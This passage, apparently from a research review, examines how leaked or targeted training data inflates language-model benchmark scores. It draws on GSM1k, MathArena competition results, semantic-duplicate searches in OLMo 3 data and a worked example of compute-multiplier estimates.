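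They also checked that the two sets were equally difficult. Annotators who saw four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, another group solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 GSM1k problems. Two language models that predate GSM8K's publication also scored about the same on both sets.

Zhang and colleagues tested each model with two prompts. The standard prompt included worked examples from GSM8K, and the alternative used other examples and a different answer format.

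| Model | GSM8K (%) | GSM1k (%) | Drop (points) | Drop with the alternative prompt (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 55.2 | 54.4 | 0.8 | −1.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.2 | 44.8 | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 81.7 | 80.6 | 1.1 | −3.4 |
| Mistral Medium | 79.0 | 75.5 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
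| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 | −0.6 |

The largest drop was 8 points, for Yi-6B-Chat. Almost every Phi and Mistral model did worse on the new problems, while the frontier models of the time did about equally well on both sets. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of overfitting. Zhang and colleagues doubt that Mistral cleaned the training data for only its largest model, so they suspect that stronger models learn the underlying arithmetic even if they have seen the test problems.

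Phi-2 and Llama 2 70B are useful to compare because their public scores were similar, although Llama has over 25 times as many parameters. Phi-2 scored 1.4 points higher than Llama on GSM8K, the public test, but 4 points lower on GSM1k, the new one. A researcher who set a threshold of 55% would count Phi-2 as a success on GSM8K and a failure on GSM1k.

These drops correspond to fairly modest differences in compute. With the GSM8K slope estimated from the Databricks runs (1.40 in log-odds per tenfold increase in compute), Phi-2's drop is equivalent to a 1.5-fold difference in compute. With the flatter MMLU-Pro slope of 0.79, it is equivalent to a 2.1-fold difference. Math-Shepherd, a mathematics model, has the largest drop in log-odds, equivalent to a 2.1-fold difference with the GSM8K slope and a 3.6-fold difference with the MMLU-Pro slope.

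The standard error of a drop is about two points for mid-range scores, so many of the smaller drops could be due to chance. The results also depend on the prompt. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter mathematics model scored 18.7% on GSM8K with the standard prompt and did 3 points better on GSM1k. With the alternative prompt, it scored 76.0% on GSM8K and did 6 points worse on GSM1k. The pattern across model families was more reliable than the figures for individual models.

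Leaked test questions explain only part of the pattern. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test, which is usually higher if the model has trained on that text. This measure had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the size of the drop. But Math-Shepherd had a large drop despite assigning the test a fairly low probability, while the Llemma models had small drops and assigned it a fairly high one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers may have collected data resembling the benchmark or chosen the version of a model that scored best on it.

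### New competition problems

Mathematics competitions supply new problems every year, so researchers don't have to write their own. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) test models on competitions soon after they take place and collect four answers to each problem from each model.

One test for leaks compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME. One year's problems may be harder than another's, so the test used human contestants as a baseline. A model that matched a given percentile of contestants in 2025 should match the same percentile in 2024. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher than expected on the 2024 problems, and one, QwQ-Preview-32B, scored about 40 points higher. The excess was much smaller on HMMT, a less prominent competition run by university students.

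Practice with competition-style problems would raise scores in both years, so leaked 2024 problems are a better explanation for the excess. The comparison assumes that a change in difficulty affects models and people alike, which may not be true, but it's hard to see how that could account for 40 points.

Balunovic and colleagues also found that eight of the 30 AIME problems from 2025 had already appeared online in a similar form, so even a new competition can contain problems that are not new. The eight were mostly easy and had little effect on the results.

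Scores on harder competitions can separate models that look equal on AIME.

| Model | AIME 2025 (%) | HMMT 2025 (%) | CMIMC 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 90.0 | 90.0 | 85.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 89.2 | 75.0 | 72.5 |
| GLM 4.5 | 93.3 | 77.5 | 71.3 |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 83.3 | 69.2 | 70.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.5 | 89.2 | 83.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.5 | 82.5 | 58.1 |

OpenAI's two gpt-oss models are within a point of each other on AIME, but the larger one is 15 points ahead on HMMT and 13 ahead on CMIMC, another university competition. A threshold of 85% on AIME would make the smaller model look as capable as the larger one for much less compute. The gap may be smaller on AIME because of targeting, or because both models were close to the maximum score, which left little room for the larger one to do better. OpenAI released both models after these competitions, so this compares a prominent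 test with less prominent ones rather than old problems with unseen ones.

Model size doesn't explain the other rows. GLM 4.5 scored 10 points higher than its smaller version, Air, on AIME but less than a point higher on CMIMC. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model at the time, had the lowest CMIMC score in the table.

The same data is also evidence of real progress. Models released before September 2024 scored below 10% on HMMT 2025, and scores rose rapidly once reasoning models arrived. Some of those reasoning models came out before the competition, so they can't have trained on its problems. Model rankings on AIME, HMMT and CMIMC also agree well, with rank correlations above 0.8. The gains in competition mathematics therefore carry over to new competition problems, though reasoning models achieve them partly by using more compute when they answer.

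### Private tests

A private test keeps its questions secret, so developers can't train on them directly. *Joint or Per-Option?* (2026) compares scores on public and private tests for small language models that choose among fixed options, the largest with about a billion parameters. Across 208 leaderboard entries, the correlation between public scores and scores on a private test of the same skills was 0.98.

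That is good evidence that public scores can rank very different models correctly, but it doesn't rule out inflation. If targeting raised every public score by the same amount, the correlation would not change. The correlation may also hide mistakes about individual changes in training data. The developers' internal tests failed to predict private scores, because scores on those tests shifted with the training data. A developer who chose a data mixture using such tests could have counted an improvement that would not appear on the private test.

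### Altered problems and semantic duplicates

Rewording a problem takes less work than writing a new one. For *MathConstruct* (2025), a benchmark of problems that ask for a mathematical object with given properties, researchers had GPT-4o reword the problem statements and tested 12 models on both versions. The scores were nearly the same. The only notable drop was 4.0 points, for o1-mini, and it was not statistically significant after correcting for the 12 comparisons.

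This suggests that the models had not memorised the wording. It is weaker evidence about whether they had been trained on the same kinds of problem, because a reworded problem has the same solution. *GSM-plus-mini*, a set of altered GSM8K problems, has a similar limitation. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* reports that models ranked much the same on it as on GSM8K, even without equal preparation, while the rankings on MathQA were quite different. The altered problems share GSM8K's format, so a model trained on that format keeps its advantage.

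Training data can also contain reworded test problems, which Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues call semantic duplicates (*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, 2026). A training item is a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the first is enough to solve the second, even if they share almost no words. For example, one problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, is to write a function that flattens a nested list. The OLMo 3 training data contains a different function that does the same thing.

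They searched all of OLMo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pre-training data, about 260 gigabytes of text in total. The search had three steps:

1. They converted training and test items into embeddings and, for each test item, kept the 0.1% of training items most similar to it.
2. From these they took either the closest 100 or a random 100 in each dataset, and a language model judged whether each was a semantic duplicate.
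3. A stronger model checked the pairs that the first had flagged.

The researchers labelled 190 pairs by hand and found that the first model had wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates. It missed more of the real duplicates, including 30% of the CodeForces pairs that overlapped only partly.

Every MBPP problem and 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a competitive programming site, had at least one semantic duplicate. The search probably undercounted duplicates, because it covered so little of the pre-training data. The published filters that developers use to remove test items caught few of them. No single filter removed more than 6.5%, and all of them together removed 11% for CodeForces and under 1% for MBPP.

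The search also found that OLMo 3's reinforcement learning data contained exact copies of at least half of the test set for ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles. The OLMo team has since corrected this.

The prevalence of MBPP duplicates doesn't by itself show that a score is inflated. Flattening a list is an elementary programming task, and any large collection of code will include it many times. Learning to write such functions is useful whether or not a benchmark tests them.

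### What training on duplicates does to scores

Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned the instruction-tuned version of OLMo 3 7B on duplicates of half of each benchmark, then tested it on that half, the unseen half and a related control benchmark. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote the worked answers for the training data.

| Benchmark and fine-tuning data | Seen half (%) | Unseen half (%) | Control benchmark (%) |
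|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, no fine-tuning | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR, exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR, semantic duplicates | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| ZebraLogic, no fine-tuning | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic, exact duplicates | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| MBPP, no fine-tuning | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP, exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
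| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

Training on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test, raised the score by about 20 points on both halves. Simple memorisation would have raised it only on the half with duplicates in the training data. Training on items that resembled MuSR problems only in their embeddings had almost no effect. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates barely helped, and one combination of changes to the puzzles lowered the score by more than 8 points.

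Spiesberger and colleagues find that the gain extends to unseen questions from the same benchmark but mostly not to related benchmarks, an overall pattern they call "shallow generalization." They conclude that such duplicates confound scores on these benchmarks, but stress that the gains are real. They also hypothesize, but have not tested, that rising scores on reasoning benchmarks partly reflect an increase in duplicates.

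The evidence that the gains stop at the benchmark is weak, because two of the three controls are poor. OLMo 3 scores close to chance on TrueDetective, the control for MuSR, so a flat score there could just mean that the test is too hard. The control for ZebraLogic is a set of ARC science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles. The researchers acknowledge both problems. HumanEval, the control for MBPP, is a much better match because it also tests short programs and the model starts well above zero. Semantic duplicates raised the HumanEval score by almost 12 points, more than they raised the MBPP score. That increase is only about twice its standard error, but it comes from the best control in the study and suggests that the gains carry over to other tests.

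They also tested a more realistic number of duplicates. From the MBPP search, they estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate a given test item. They then fine-tuned three base models on 10,000 ordinary examples, or on the same set with 500 examples replaced by semantic duplicates of MuSR questions, four for each of 125 questions. After ten passes, the models trained on duplicates scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than those trained on ordinary data. If the MMLU-Pro slope applied to MuSR, a ten-point gain from 50% would match the gain from using about 3.3 times the compute.

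For OLMo 3, part of this difference came from the model trained on ordinary data, whose score fell from 57.4% to 51.0%. The effect was clearer in the two Qwen models. The amount of duplicate data used is also realistic only for simple programming exercises. Spiesberger and colleagues found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the data they searched, so the experiment shows how such duplicates could affect scores but doesn't measure how much they have raised published MuSR scores.

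### How long leaked questions keep their effect

The effect of leaked test questions depends on what training follows them. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) describes models that saw five copies of a test set during pre-training. The GSM8K score jumped when the copies appeared, then fell back to the level of a model that had not seen them as training continued. Post-training restored some of the difference, up to 4% in the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters). Supervised fine-tuning usually restored more than reinforcement learning did.

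Test questions have a longer-lasting effect when they are repeated more often in the training data. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), questions repeated 144 times still had a statistically significant effect after a long period of further training. The earlier experiment with the MATH test set showed that even a single copy can matter in small models, but *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* also reports that more training on fresh text dilutes the effect. Fine-tuning on MATH's own training problems can lower a contaminated model's test score by overwriting what it had memorised.

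These results suggest that a leak should do the most damage in the final stage of pre-training, when little text follows to dilute it. Developers also concentrate exam-like data in that stage, which makes a leak there more likely. But none of these experiments compares an early leak with a late one in a large model.

Leaks also affect models that researchers use as clean starting points. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some recent base models can reproduce complete test questions and reference answers from 20 benchmarks. Giving no credit for these questions lowers some models' scores substantially and changes their ranking. A model might have solved some of the leaked questions anyway, so the corrected scores are closer to a lower limit than to a best estimate.

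### What carries over from mathematics and code

The full GSM1k results allow another comparison, because they include three groups of related models. Meta made Code Llama by training Llama 2 further on code. The developers of Xwin-Math fine-tuned Llama 2 on mathematics problems. These are the GSM1k scores with the standard prompt:

| Parameters | Llama 2 (%) | Code Llama (%) | Xwin-Math (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
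| 7 billion | 11.6 | 13.3 | 49.2 |
| 13 billion | 24.6 | 21.5 | 59.6 |
| 70 billion | 54.4 | 45.4 | 77.2 |

Fine-tuning on mathematics greatly improved performance on problems that none of these models could have seen. Measured in log-odds, 82% to 99% of the gain on GSM8K carried over to GSM1k. With the slope of 1.40, the gain on the new problems is equivalent to using about 27 times the compute for the smallest model, 12 times for the middle one and 6 times for the largest. The exact multipliers assume the same slope at every size, but the smaller models clearly gained more.

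Most of what these models learned was real skill at school arithmetic, so replacing GSM8K with new problems of the same type would remove little of the effect of targeted data. These scores can't show whether that skill helps with anything else.

Further training on code did not improve arithmetic in the same way. The 7-billion-parameter model gained less than two points with the standard prompt and lost about three with the alternative one, and the two larger models got worse with both. Meta's versions trained further on Python scored lower on GSM1k than the ordinary Code Llama models of the same size. These results apply to specialising a finished model, and mixing code into the original pre-training data could have a different effect.

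The controlled experiments described earlier also had mixed results. Late code and mathematics data improved reading comprehension, and synthetic word problems helped with other mathematics tests. However, data matched to common benchmarks lowered scores on untargeted ones, and OLMo 3's emphasis on technical data came with slightly worse general knowledge. The benefits seem most reliable for related skills, and knowledge of unrelated facts is most likely to suffer because technical text replaces the pages that contain them.

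Training on a type of problem can also outweigh a difference in model size. In *Train Once, Answer All*, a 546-million-parameter model trained on mathematical reasoning problems did better on such problems than a model about twice its size without that training. The larger model did better still once it received the same training.

### Other reasons a model may fail a new test

A model can score lower on a new test for reasons other than targeting. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) describes a reasoning model that solved 58.5% of AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 but only 36.7% of those from 2025. The model also finished its reasoning on only 37% of the newer problems, compared with 62% of the older ones, and every answer it finished on the newer problems was correct. The researchers conclude that the newer problems were probably harder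 or less familiar, although the drop in score alone looks like memorisation.

They do see a trace of memorisation in the problems the model failed to finish. It still gave the right answer to 6.6% of the older ones, but to none of the 19 from 2025. At a rate of 6.6%, the model would get all 19 wrong about 27% of the time, so the difference could easily be chance.

Small competitions generally have this problem. With 30 problems and four answers to each, Balunovic and colleagues' method gives a margin of about 8 points either way for a score of 75%. The uncertainty about how the model would do on a different set of 30 problems is larger, because four answers to the same problem tend to be right or wrong together.

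A new test can also be too hard to distinguish between models. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) uses a cipher that shifts each letter by a fixed number of places in the alphabet. GPT-4o solved up to 82% of the problems with a shift of three and up to 34% with a shift of nine. Llama 3.1 8B solved none in any version. The task was too hard for it, but that doesn't mean its results on other benchmarks came from targeting. Counting wrong letters instead of wrong answers showed that the larger Llama and Qwen models did better than the smaller ones.

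A gap between scores on public benchmarks and new tests can also come from a lack of knowledge. *FINESSE-Bench* (2026) compares established public finance benchmarks with newer tests modelled on professional exams and practice. Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, scored 86% on the public benchmarks and 58% to 59% on two groups of new tests. Several frontier models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, had much smaller gaps, while small models specialised in finance often had large ones. Either training on public finance questions or a lack of professional knowledge in small models could produce this pattern. To separate the explanations, a researcher would need small models that had never trained on finance questions but still scored well on the public benchmarks. If their scores fell as much on the new tests, targeting would not be the cause.

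### A hypothetical example of the effect on a multiplier

This invented example shows how the choice of test changes an efficiency estimate. Suppose an older model, trained without targeted data, needed 8 × 10²² FLOP to score 60% on a public arithmetic test. Two years later, a smaller model trained on targeted data scores 60% with 10²² FLOP. On the public test, the compute multiplier is 8, or 2.8× a year.

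Researchers now write a new test of the same type. The older model again scores 60%, but the newer one scores 52%. With a slope of 1.40, the newer model's recipe would need 1.7 times the compute to reach 60%, so the multiplier falls to 8/1.7, or 4.7. On an untargeted reasoning test where the older model also scores 60%, the newer one scores 45%. Its recipe would need 2.7 times the compute to reach 60%, so the multiplier is 3.0.

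| Test | Older model (%) | Newer model (%) | Compute the newer recipe needs for 60% (FLOP) | Multiplier | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 60 | 60 | 1.0 × 10²² | 8.0 | 2.8 |
| New, same type | 60 | 52 | 1.7 × 10²² | 4.7 | 2.2 |
| Untargeted | 60 | 45 | 2.7 × 10²² | 3.0 | 1.7 |

In this example, the inflation factor is 1.7 on the new test of the same type and 2.7 on the untargeted test, so a researcher who used only the new test would miss much of the effect.

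Without the older model's score on the new test, a reader would attribute the newer model's whole eight-point drop to targeting, even if harder questions caused part of it. Suppose the new arithmetic test was slightly harder, and the older model scored 56% on it instead of 60%. The older recipe would then need 1.3 times its original compute to reach the threshold, and the multiplier would be 6.1 instead of 4.7.

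The size of the test matters just as much. If the new test had 200 questions, the 95% margin of error on the newer model's 52% score would be about 7 points either way. With the older model's score fixed at 60%, the multiplier could then be anywhere from about 3 to 7.5. That range includes both almost no inflation and as much inflation as the untargeted test showed.
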